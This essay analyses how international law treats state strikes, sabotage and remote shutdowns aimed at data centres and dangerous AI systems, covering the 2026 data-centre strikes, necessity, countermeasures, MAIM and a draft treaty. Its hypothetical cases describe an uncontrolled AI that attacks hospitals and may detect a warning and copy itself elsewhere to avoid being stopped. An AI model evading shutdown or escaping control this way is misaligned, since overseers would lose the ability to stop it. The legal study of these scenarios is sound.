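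### The strikes of 2026

Three sets of strikes in 2026 show how belligerents have justified attacking data centres.

| Date | Targets | Reported effects | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 March | Two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates; a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain | Fires, power failures, water damage, and outages in banking and delivery apps | Iranian state television: to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy |
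| Late September | At least six Ukrainian data centres, and sites of the telecoms companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom | About 100,000 households in the Kyiv region lost fixed-line internet after one strike; several television channels went off air after another | Russia: the centres served Ukraine's armed forces |
| 7–11 October | Three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | Two shut down completely and one lost part of its equipment; email, taxis, payments and cloud services failed | Ukraine: retaliation |

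Just Security could not reach a firm conclusion on the Amazon strikes, because nobody has said publicly whether any army was using the data centres. The United States generally requires its cloud suppliers to keep military data on American soil or on government premises, which makes heavy American military use less likely. If no army was using the centres or was almost certain to use them, Iran attacked civilian objects. The reason broadcast on Iranian television weakens Iran's position, because an attacker has to establish what a building is for before striking it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered from copies elsewhere.

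Russia's justification is closer to what the law requires. Its defence ministry said that data centres run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar gave Ukraine's forces high-speed internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). If so, those buildings made an effective contribution to military action, but Russia still had to weigh the harm to civilians. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a strike on 26 September shut down a centre run by another company, Cosmonova, and interrupted the television broadcasts. Russia would need separate evidence of military use there.

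Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion and may therefore strike deep inside Russia, but its stated reason for striking Yandex data centers is legally the weakest. President Zelensky told reporters, "We always respond in kind" (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. However, whether a target is civilian does not depend on the attacker's explanation. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites reportedly house the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI, and the buildings could qualify as military targets if Russia's army was using the supercomputers or was going to.

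The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set back Russia's AI development, because the supercomputers run on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Schmitt says an advantage must be military to count, so slowing a rival's technology industry is not enough by itself. The same requirement would apply to bombing a foreign AI project because it is getting ahead.

### An AI that serves no army

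All three belligerents could at least claim that an enemy army was using the buildings, but in case 1 no army is using the data centre. Just Security's reading of the definition requires the object itself to serve the military, and a study group of the International Law Association requires a close link between the object and the fighting. The company's data centre appears to meet neither requirement. The host's army gains nothing from the AI and may be helping to stop it.

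The acting state could reply that Article 52(2) does not specify whose military action the object must support. If the AI behaves like a military cyber unit, it would be odd for the building to be a lawful target only if soldiers were carrying out the attacks. This is a serious argument, but it requires a very broad reading of "military", because the AI is not fighting for anyone.

No court has decided the point, and the building probably remains civilian under the usual reading. Roscini accepts that the law of self-defence can allow a strike on a civilian object if that is essential to stop the attack, but the law of armed conflict never does. The acting state could therefore have a right to defend itself but no lawful way to bomb the building.

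The building would become a military objective if the host's army took over the AI and used it. The acting state might also argue that, once the two countries are fighting, an AI that cuts power to the acting state's air bases is contributing to the host's military action. But that argument cannot justify the first missile, and it relies on a conflict that the acting state started.

A state has a better chance of avoiding the targeting rules if its operation is not an "attack", which in law means an act of violence. The Lieber Institute finds that no targeting rule applies to one disruption of payment systems and customer service, which ended within days and left the systems intact. By the same reasoning, a remote command that stops the AI and leaves the servers working is probably not an attack. The law is less settled if the servers stay unusable. Even an operation that is not an attack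 has limits. One national position in CCDCOE's *Military objectives* requires constant care to spare civilians and protects the computer systems of medical facilities.

### Stopping the AI in case 1

If the host refuses to cut the AI's connections, the acting state could consider the following measures. The table assumes that the AI's attack gives the acting state a right of self-defence.

| Measure | Under self-defence | Under the law of armed conflict |
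|---|---|---|
| Taking its own hospitals and grid offline | Rules out force if it would reliably stop the harm | No restriction |
| Remotely stopping only the AI's servers | Easiest forcible measure to justify, if it is force at all | Probably not an attack if the servers still work afterwards |
| Cutting the building's power | Harder to justify, because other users may be hurt | An attack if it foreseeably kills people or wrecks equipment |
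| Missile on the building | Only if nothing smaller would work in time, and the total harm is not excessive | Unlawful on the usual reading, unless an army uses the building |
| Destroying the regional grid | Disproportionate, since most of it has nothing to do with the AI | Unlawful unless the parts hit are military objectives |

The state should start with the smallest measure that is likely to work. It does not have to attempt a remote shutdown that its engineers expect to fail, but it should record their reasons, because other governments will ask for them.

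Suppose only a missile would stop the AI, and an army has moved into the building, making it a lawful target. The attacking state must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning would let the technicians leave, but the AI might detect the evacuation or read the message, and copy itself elsewhere before the strike. The state could reasonably skip the warning if it had evidence of this risk. It would then have to count the technicians among the expected deaths and consider striking when fewer of them are at work.

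### Stopping the copies in case 3

Force against the five copies is necessary only if it would stop the attack, and one surviving copy may be enough to restart it. Suppose the acting state has an independent 80% chance of destroying each copy it targets. Its chance of destroying all five is then only 33%. If three hosts remove their own copies, two remain and the chance rises to 64%. Asking the hosts for help can therefore make force more effective, and it also respects their sovereignty.

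The acting state also has to add up the harm in all five countries, because proportionality in self-defence applies to the response as a whole. Five strikes that each kill ten people count as one response that kills fifty. Under the law of armed conflict, however, the state must assess each building separately, so an army's use of the data centre in one host state doesn't make the other four data centres military objectives.

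Host E, which knows where its copy is and leaves it running, is the most tempting target for a missile. But if host D still cannot find its own copy, the system could spread again within hours of a strike on E. The strike would then have killed civilians in E for a short delay, which is hard to call proportionate unless the acting state can use those hours to protect its hospitals or find the copy in D. If the acting state can delete E's copy remotely, it cannot justify the missile, because deletion would gain the same few hours with far less harm.

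## The plea of necessity and countermeasures

Self-defence is doubtful or unavailable in all three cases, mainly because it requires an armed attack, which the plea of necessity does not. A state that pleads necessity admits that it broke an obligation, but argues that it should not be held responsible because it had no other way to save something essential from a grave danger. The danger can come from a storm, a financial collapse, a private hacker or a machine, and the state whose rights are infringed need not have done anything wrong. The plea therefore seems to fit the case of an AI that no government directs, running in a country that is doing its best to stop it.

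*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) gives an example close to case 1. The operators of a Norwegian gas pipeline notice dangerous swings in pressure and have only hours before the pipe bursts. Security specialists find malware in the control systems and trace it to a server near Moscow. They don't know who owns the server, but they could destroy it with malware of their own. To plead necessity, Norway would not have to show that Russia was behind the operation, or even that Russia had failed in its duty of due diligence.

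A plea this broad is easy to abuse. In August 1914, Germany relied on necessity to justify occupying Luxembourg and Belgium, and its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law". While the International Law Commission was drafting its articles on state responsibility, Britain objected that the plea would be "open to very serious abuse". The Commission kept it but worded Article 25 as a prohibition. A state may not invoke necessity unless:

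- its act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights it breaches, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation it breaks does not rule out the plea;
- it has not itself contributed to the situation.

### A wrecked tanker and an unfinished dam

In March 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Britain had destroyed foreign private property to stop a danger that no state had caused on purpose, and a state acting against a dangerous AI in another country would be trying to do roughly the same.

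Britain's 1967 bombing of the wrecked tanker Torrey Canyon is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the wreck was not on another state's territory and its crew had already left. Britain gave no legal justification, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. They later agreed on a convention for such emergencies, which suggests that they did not want to rely on the plea of necessity in future.

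The leading judgment concerns dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared damage to groundwater, wildlife and Budapest's drinking water, and it later pleaded "ecological necessity". In 1997, the International Court of Justice confirmed that necessity is part of customary law and that the state invoking it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. The court rejected Hungary's plea on several grounds, which show how strict each condition is.

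### What counts as essential

The court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, so an interest can be essential even when the state's survival is not at stake. The hospitals and power supplies in case 1 would easily qualify as essential interests.

The interest may also belong to the international community as a whole. If the system in case 2 would endanger everybody, that general danger can therefore support a plea of necessity under Article 25, although it weakens a claim of self-defence.

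### How certain the peril must be

Hungary had repeatedly asked for more research, and its own Academy of Sciences wrote that a trustworthy forecast would take at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. The court held that such uncertainties could not establish a peril and that "mere apprehension" was not enough. Imminence means immediacy or proximity and goes far beyond possibility. But the judges added that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already clearly "certain and inevitable".

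This makes timing less important and evidence more important. In case 2, the 21 days before the system is finished matter less than they do in self-defence. If engineers could prove that the system would escape and start killing people, the acting state could call the peril imminent today. But if the chance of an attack were 9%, as in the earlier example, the state could not call the attack certain.

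The acting state might reply that the peril is the risk itself. The judges accepted that the word "peril" implies risk. A well-measured 9% chance of a million deaths is more than a vague fear. The Commission thinks that some uncertainty does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Lahmann likewise says that states need some leeway because nobody can be certain about the future.

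That reply would be persuasive if the 9% came from repeated tests of similar systems. In case 2, it would come from multiplying intelligence agencies' guesses, and the judges' insistence on certainty for distant perils counts heavily against relying on such a figure. The judges in the Danube case also declined to decide which side's scientists were right. If the host's engineers and the acting state's agencies disagreed about whether anyone could control the system, a court might again find the peril unproven without settling the technical dispute.

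### The only way

The judges rejected Hungary's plea partly because it had other options. It could have discharged gravel into the river to protect its bed, or purified river water for Budapest. The judges gave no weight to the higher cost of purification. They also noted that ongoing negotiations might have changed the project or extended its deadlines.

In case 1, the acting state would therefore have to try the same alternatives as in self-defence, however inconvenient, such as disconnecting its own hospitals. Help from other states and international organisations also counts as an alternative.

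The Commission counts only lawful alternatives when deciding whether a measure is the "only way". Otherwise, a state that could stop the AI by disabling either its servers or its network link could do neither, because neither would be the only way. If every effective measure breaks some rule, the sensible reading is that the state may choose the least harmful one and must stop once the danger has passed.

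### Whose interests give way

A plea of necessity requires that the interest at risk outweigh the interest that the acting state harms, and the acting state cannot judge this by its own values alone. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a defence for breaking an obligation to a "less imperilled State". Deleting an AI from one rented server to keep hospitals running passes this test easily. Shutting down a data centre that the host's own hospitals depend on probably fails it, even if leaving the centre running would cause more patients to die abroad, because the lives of the host's patients are also an essential interest and the plea has no simple rule for offsetting one group of deaths against another.

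### Whether necessity can excuse force

A peremptory norm is a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside by treaty. Under Article 26, no excuse in the Commission's articles covers a breach of such a norm. Nearly everyone agrees that the ban on aggression, the gravest form of unlawful force, is peremptory, but lawyers disagree about whether the rest of the ban on force is too. Necessity might excuse a small use of force, but only if the rest of the ban is not peremptory.

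In *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations*, Kajtár (2021) sets out both views and rejects necessity as an excuse for any use of force. Those who favour the narrow bar, such as Agius and Johnstone, rely on ambiguous wording in a 1980 Commission report. They can also point out that the Commission's 2001 list of clearly accepted peremptory norms mentions aggression, not force in general. Kajtár replies that the 1980 report treats the ban on "any forcible violation of the territorial integrity" of another state as undoubtedly peremptory. The Commission's 2001 sources, including the Nicaragua judgment, also concern Article 2(4) as a whole.

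Kajtár's view has more support. *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force* challenges the orthodox position but acknowledges that an "overwhelming majority" of scholars treat the ban on force as peremptory.

Kajtár's other argument holds even if the ban on force is not peremptory. The Charter already provides for emergencies through self-defence and the Security Council. If necessity excused force whenever a claim of self-defence failed, the limits on self-defence would have little effect. Article 25 itself rules out the plea where the obligation excludes it, even implicitly. This objection is better than the one about peremptory norms because it does not depend on where aggression ends and lesser force begins.

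State practice offers little support for the view that necessity can excuse a use of force. According to Kajtár, only Belgium has invoked necessity to defend one since 1945, and only twice, for its intervention in the Congo in 1960 and for NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Yugoslavia answered that nobody can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. The International Court of Justice later found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided the point.

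Vidmar's *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* defends the plea with an example borrowed from the lawyer Vaughan Lowe. A legal system can give emergency drivers permission to speed, or it can keep the speed limit for everyone and excuse the driver who was rushing to hospital. Vidmar prefers the excuse because it leaves the rule intact. A state that struck first, or used force in another state that was unable to stop an attacker, would then always be acting illegally, but it could ask to be excused afterwards. The Commission's view that the *Caroline* incident was really a case of necessity supports this approach.

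Pleading necessity would be more honest than stretching words such as "imminent" to fit the case. But Vidmar does not explain how the plea overcomes Article 26. A predictable excuse also works much like permission, because the ban will do little to restrain a government whose lawyers expect it to be excused.

The table shows what each view would mean for three ways of stopping the AI.

| Operation | If the whole ban on force is peremptory | If only the ban on aggression is peremptory |
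|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | Plea available only if the shutdown is not force | Plea also arguable for a shutdown that is force but does little harm |
| Commando raid to destroy hardware | No plea, unless the damage is too slight to be force | Plea arguable if the raid is small and brief and hurts nobody |
| Air strike | No plea | Probably no plea, because the UN's definition of aggression includes bombardment |

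The definition leaves a small opening, since the Security Council may decide that an act was not grave enough to be aggression. A single missile strike on an empty building might fall below that threshold. Even under the narrow bar, the state would still have to answer Kajtár's argument that the Charter excludes the plea.

Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of the law of armed conflict, because states wrote those rules for emergencies and allowed for military necessity where they wanted to. The plea therefore does not make bombing a civilian data centre lawful in case 1.

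### What governments say about cyber emergencies

The plea is most useful for cyber operations that do not amount to a use of force. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects statements accepting it in principle from the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 also allows the plea, but only when an essential interest faces grave and imminent peril and there is no other means of protecting it. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay on the rule, notes that necessity had attracted much less attention than self-defense or countermeasures.

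Germany explains the conditions for necessity in the most detail. It says a state may carry out "active counter-operations" in some situations where neither self-defence nor countermeasures are available. In its view, protecting citizens from serious physical harm is always an essential interest, and large-scale loss of function can be a grave peril even if nobody is injured. The more important the interest is to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril has to be. The Dutch government names the electricity grid, the water supply and banking as essential interests, and thinks losing virtually the whole internet could justify the plea. Neither government requires the victim state to establish who is responsible before acting.

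Norway's statement is the most useful for case 3. If a harmful operation uses infrastructure in a third country, Norway thinks the victim may, under certain conditions, disrupt or destroy the operation there, even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. Norway's example concerns an "internationally wrongful" operation, which implies a state is behind it. But Norway also says the victim need not attribute the operation to any state, and its general rule covers any grave peril, "whether cyber in nature or not".

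In these eight statements, no government claims that necessity excuses force, and France requires the measures to "remain peaceful". The eight governments are also a small, mostly European sample. Their statements show that the plea is credible in cyber emergencies, but not how widely other states would accept it if their own servers were the target.

### Countermeasures

Countermeasures are otherwise illegal acts that a state takes in response to another state's breach of international law, so they require a wrong by the host state. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* set out the rules, mainly in Articles 49 to 54.

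The acting state may take countermeasures against a host state that breaches its duty of due diligence by knowingly leaving the AI running, but not against one that tries hard to stop it and fails. If the acting state is wrong about the breach, its own operation is illegal.

A countermeasure must aim to make the host state comply with its obligations, not to punish it or simply remove the problem. This requirement fits poorly with shutting down a dangerous AI, because the acting state mainly wants the system stopped and may not care whether the host changes its behaviour. However, if the host's breach is leaving the system running, disabling the system comes close to enforcing the host's duty. The effects must also be commensurate with the injury, and countermeasures may not involve force.

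A countermeasure must, as far as possible, allow the host to resume normal relations once it complies, so the state should prefer measures it can undo. Wiping the only copy of a model is permanent, whereas encrypting it has much the same immediate effect and can be undone by handing over the key once the host has agreed to safeguards. If an AI is killing patients, deletion may be the only measure that works, and the words "as far as possible" leave some room for it.

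Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the host to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases, the state may skip the notification and the offer, but the text makes no such exception for the initial demand. In case 1, the demand could be one short message asking the host to disconnect the AI. Some governments want more freedom. In 2018, Wright said that Britain did not consider itself always obliged to give prior notice when responding to covert cyber intrusions. The argument for secrecy is at least as strong here, because a warning could give an AI time to copy itself.

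An ally may have better cyber forces than the victim, but it is unclear whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice rejected this justification, at least for the American measures before it. Article 54 leaves room for "lawful measures" by other states when the host has breached an obligation to the international community as a whole, but does not specify whether these include countermeasures. Estonia argued in 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support an injured state. France rejected the idea the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it saw too little state practice to support it.

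An ally may have a stronger defence under necessity if the AI endangers everyone, since it can then invoke the international community's interest itself. If only the victim is in danger, the ally's position depends on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. A justification makes the victim's operation lawful, so helping with it should normally be lawful too. An excuse of the kind Vidmar describes leaves the operation wrongful and protects only the state that was in danger. Lahmann treats the position of helpers as one of the unresolved questions about the plea.

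### Distress and force majeure

The Commission's articles contain two related but much narrower excuses. One of them, distress, covers an official who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The standard example is a pilot who enters foreign airspace to escape a storm. An engineer at a state hospital who disables a server abroad to keep patients' ventilators running might have an argument, because those patients are in the hospital's care. A cyber command protecting the whole population has no such relationship with the people in danger, so it would have to plead necessity.

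Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. A state that shuts down servers in another country does so by choice, so it cannot rely on this excuse. A government whose own AI had caused damage abroad would be more likely to invoke it.

Albader (2023) argues in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* that states should not be able to escape responsibility for their autonomous weapons by pleading force majeure. An accident alone does not establish the plea. In 1906, French officers at firing practice on a warship unintentionally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay. A state also cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. A ministry that deployed an AI agent after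 the incidents of 2026 could hardly deny accepting some risk that the agent would break into other systems.

### Deleting copies in uninvolved states

Necessity is the acting state's best argument for disabling servers in case 3, as long as the operation does not amount to a use of force. The acting state needs the plea only for the servers in D and E, because A removes its own copy, B has consented and C accepts foreign engineers.

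Host D cannot find its copy of the AI and does not answer offers of help. It has probably broken no obligation, so countermeasures are unavailable, but under Norway's approach the acting state could plead necessity. If the acting state has found the copy, however, it can tell D where it is. Deleting the copy remotely is then the only way to prevent the harm if D still does not act, or if the copy would do serious harm before D could act. The acting state must also find out what else the server does, because wiping a machine that controls D's water supply would seriously impair one of D's essential interests.

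Host E knowingly leaves its copy running. The acting state could demand that E stop the system and then take a countermeasure, or it could plead necessity. A countermeasure is easier to justify in one respect, because it does not have to be the only way to remove the danger. Necessity is more useful if E's knowledge is hard to prove.

If one copy survived and restarted the attack, the acting state would have violated a host state's rights without safeguarding anything. Before deleting either copy, it should have a realistic plan to remove both, or at least evidence that removing one would reduce the harm long enough to matter.

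### Disabling the training run

The plea is weaker in case 2. The possible harm is grave and the interest essential, but the agencies are only forecasting that harm. The case therefore resembles Hungary's, where the harm was feared, more than that of the *Torrey Canyon*, which was already leaking oil. To strengthen the plea, the acting state would need evidence that outside engineers could check, such as tests in which earlier versions of the same system had escaped similar controls.

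The acting state also has alternatives. Diplomacy would take 10 days and the project needs 21, so a state that disabled the run on day 2 could not claim it had no other way. The claim would be much stronger by day 18, after the host had refused talks and inspectors. The operation must also achieve something. If the host has a recent copy of the unfinished model and can resume within five days, the acting state has to explain how those five days would protect anyone. It could do so if inspectors were due to arrive on the third day, but a delay with nothing planned would be hard to defend.

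The host will say that the project is essential to its economy or security. A temporary pause impairs that interest much less than destroying the model or the chips. Destroying the chips would probably also be a use of force, so the problem of Article 26 would arise again.

Countermeasures are even harder to justify, because the acting state would have to identify a rule that the project breaks. Corn and Jensen's Lieber Institute post rules out prohibited intervention in most cases. The acting state could argue that the duty to prevent environmental damage abroad, which the International Court of Justice recalled in the Danube case, also covers dangerous computing, but no court has extended it that far. If the host had signed an agreement to admit inspectors and then turned them away, the acting state would have a clear breach to respond to.

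### Whether a state in the race has contributed to the peril

If the acting state is building similar AI itself, the host could argue that its own project exists only because it feared falling behind. On that argument, the acting state helped create the danger and so can no longer plead necessity.

Hungary's plea also failed because Hungary had contributed to the situation. It had signed the treaty knowing of environmental concerns, asked for slower work in 1983 and for faster work in 1989, and then stopped building three months later. The judges held that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary had "helped, by act or omission" to bring it about. The Commission requires the contribution to be substantial, not incidental, but this test is hard to apply. In a case arising from Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, one arbitral tribunal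 found that the government's policies had contributed substantially and rejected its plea. A year after that ruling, another tribunal found no serious evidence that the government had contributed to the same crisis and accepted the plea for part of the period.

A state should not lose the plea of necessity merely because it has a rival AI programme. The host made its own decision to build the system, and such a rule would deny the plea to almost every country with a large AI industry, and these are the countries most likely to be able to stop a dangerous system remotely. The argument that the acting state contributed to the emergency is stronger if it rejected the host's offer of a mutual pause. It is stronger still if the host's project uses a model that the acting state's own laboratories sold to it or failed to protect from theft. Lahmann similarly suggests that a state that neglected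 its own cyber defences may have contributed to the emergency. In case 1, the host could therefore raise any failure to keep the hospitals' software up to date.

Racing to build the same kind of system also weakens the acting state's evidence. If its government tells a court that nobody could control such a system, the host will ask why it allows its own laboratories to build one. The acting state would need a specific answer, such as that its project uses safeguards the host has refused to adopt.

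Before it disables anything, the acting state can offer to pause its own comparable training on the same terms and under the same inspections as the host. If the host accepts, the immediate danger ends. If it refuses, the acting state can argue much more credibly that it did not create the AI race and that it had tried the alternatives.

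## Proposals for an agreed right to sabotage or strike

Existing law would almost certainly forbid a missile strike on the training run in case 2, and even remote sabotage would be hard to justify. Some writers on AI expect governments to take such action anyway, or want them to plan for it. Others have drafted a treaty that would give states a right to do it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs a research group on AI safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state raced to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project. The state would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system, and could dominate everyone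 else if it kept control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

The paper describes a ladder of escalating sabotage. Spies first find out what the rival project is doing, then insiders or hackers quietly spoil its data or training. If that fails, the next step is open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants, followed by strikes on the data centres themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. They want governments to make this ladder clear to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

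In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes the paper as forecasting that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore stop each other by force. That forecast could be right even if every step on the escalation ladder were illegal. Even if it came true, it would not change the law, because states that sabotage each other secretly make no legal claim for other states to accept.

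The forecast also depends on a rival that can see the project, is willing to attack it and gains enough by doing so. The gain may be small, because on a rough estimate even extensive attacks on a great power's AI chips would delay it by only one to five years. Suppose state A is 12 months from superintelligence and state B is 18 months away. B destroys some of A's data centres and sets A back by a year. A now needs 24 months, so B is six months ahead. Unless B also stops its own project, A now has the same reason to attack that B had, and both states could keep finding reasons to strike.

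MAIM works only while each side's AI projects are easy to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War but recommends the nearly opposite approach of making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacks on it achieve less. This strategy raises far fewer legal problems, since a state may protect its own data centres as well as it likes. However, it would do little about the danger in case 2, where the worry is that nobody could control the system, and better-protected data centres would make such a system harder to stop.

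### When deterrence becomes an illegal threat

The MAIM paper's summary exists in two versions. In one, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the other, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as the use of force, so the second version's milder wording does not by itself avoid the ban.

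In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if using force in given circumstances would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. A state may therefore warn that it will defend itself if attacked, as long as the response it describes would be necessary and proportionate. It may not threaten a preventive strike that it would have no right to carry out.

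The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a state following MAIM threatens to attack first if its rival keeps training an AI. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, which could at least in principle be self-defence. The court did not settle whether even nuclear deterrence was lawful, so MAIM would need a stronger legal argument than the one for nuclear deterrence.

A specific warning is also more likely to count as an illegal threat of force. In June 2000, Surinamese patrol boats told an oil rig in disputed waters to leave within 12 hours or "the consequences will be yours". An arbitral tribunal held in 2007 that this was an illegal threat of force, though it awarded no compensation to Guyana, which had licensed the drilling. The judges in the Nicaragua case did not think American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's border amounted to a threat. If the acting state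 in case 2 told the host to stop the run by day 20 or lose the data centre, its warning would be close to the one the patrol boats gave. A general statement that uncontrolled AI projects are "unacceptable" probably would not be a threat of force.

MAIM therefore has a problem, because deterrence works best when the rival knows exactly what will trigger an attack, but a threat that specific is easier to condemn. The lower steps of the ladder raise fewer legal problems. Threatening to corrupt training data is not a threat of force if the corruption itself would not be force, although it may be attempted coercion. Governments also make illegal threats fairly often without facing consequences, so Article 2(4)'s ban on threats is unlikely to stop a seriously frightened state.

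### What Stokes proposed

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China. He does not predict when AGI will arrive, but assumes that it is imminent or already exists.

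None of the nine recommendations in the report's summary mentions a strike, although press coverage made the report sound like a call to bomb China. The relevant recommendation is to "conduct a scenario exercise" on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others include opening diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

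Stokes discusses strikes as one option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also thinks a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. According to a Taiwanese report, 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), he said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures.

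Planning of this kind is legal. Armed forces plan for many wars that their governments have no right to start, and an exercise becomes a threat only if a government uses it to pressure someone. The legal difficulty is the purpose of the strike. The summary lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political effects. Growth and influence are not grounds for self-defence. A new military capability is not an attack, and a possible loss of control raises the same problems as case 2.

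The report's cautions make a strike harder to defend. According to CNAS's summary, AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and China's approach is "messy", with AGI not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. If Stokes is right about both, the United States could hardly argue that its survival depended on bombing a Chinese data centre.

Stokes's legal argument for stealing the technology is that China has allegedly stolen American intellectual property for years. This resembles a countermeasure, but the main purpose of taking China's AGI would be to catch up, not to end the alleged theft.

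### The Chinese reaction

The sharpest answer came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he wrote as a private citizen that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said China should respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States itself, if necessary with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. He added that China should have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu said he wanted to prevent a war by making Americans afraid to consider such a strike, and that officials on neither side discuss such a showdown in public.

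Hu's threat has a better legal basis than a MAIM threat would, because he describes a response to an attack that has already happened. A missile strike on a Chinese data centre could well be an armed attack, in which case China could lawfully defend itself. But bombing American data centres to inflict equal damage, rather than to stop further strikes, would be illegal punishment.

The Chinese news site Guancha was calmer. Its article *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) acknowledges that a think-tank report is not American policy, but complains that it poisons the atmosphere and argues that technological competition is no reason for war. It also quotes an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who considers it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might one day use them. His objection is close to the legal one that a possible future use is not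 an armed attack.

### The draft treaty's Article XII

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. A draft treaty published online alongside the book would ban such work. Its Article XII, "Protective Actions", would let any party to the treaty use force to stop it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Their overview of enforcement lists export controls, then ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans, and finally steps to "disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed". Article XII of the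 online draft describes what this disruption could involve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not exist yet.

Article XII declares that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, and cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and "longstanding precedent" for a right of self-defence that may require pre-emptive action. The precedents are much weaker than this suggests, because the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike on Osirak. The parties can declare how they read Article 51, but their declaration does not change the Charter for other UN members.

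**The trigger.** A party may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. "Imminently" here refers to how soon the forbidden computing would happen, rather than how soon an attack would. In case 2, the trigger would be met today, 21 days before the system is finished, if the project breaks the treaty's limits and the evidence is credible. Because nobody would have to forecast whether the system would attack anyone, the trigger is much easier to apply than the tests for self-defence, but it also falls well outside them.

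A fairly small project could also count as a breach. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, four times their threshold. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A strike under Article XII would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and the target would have to be working towards superintelligence.

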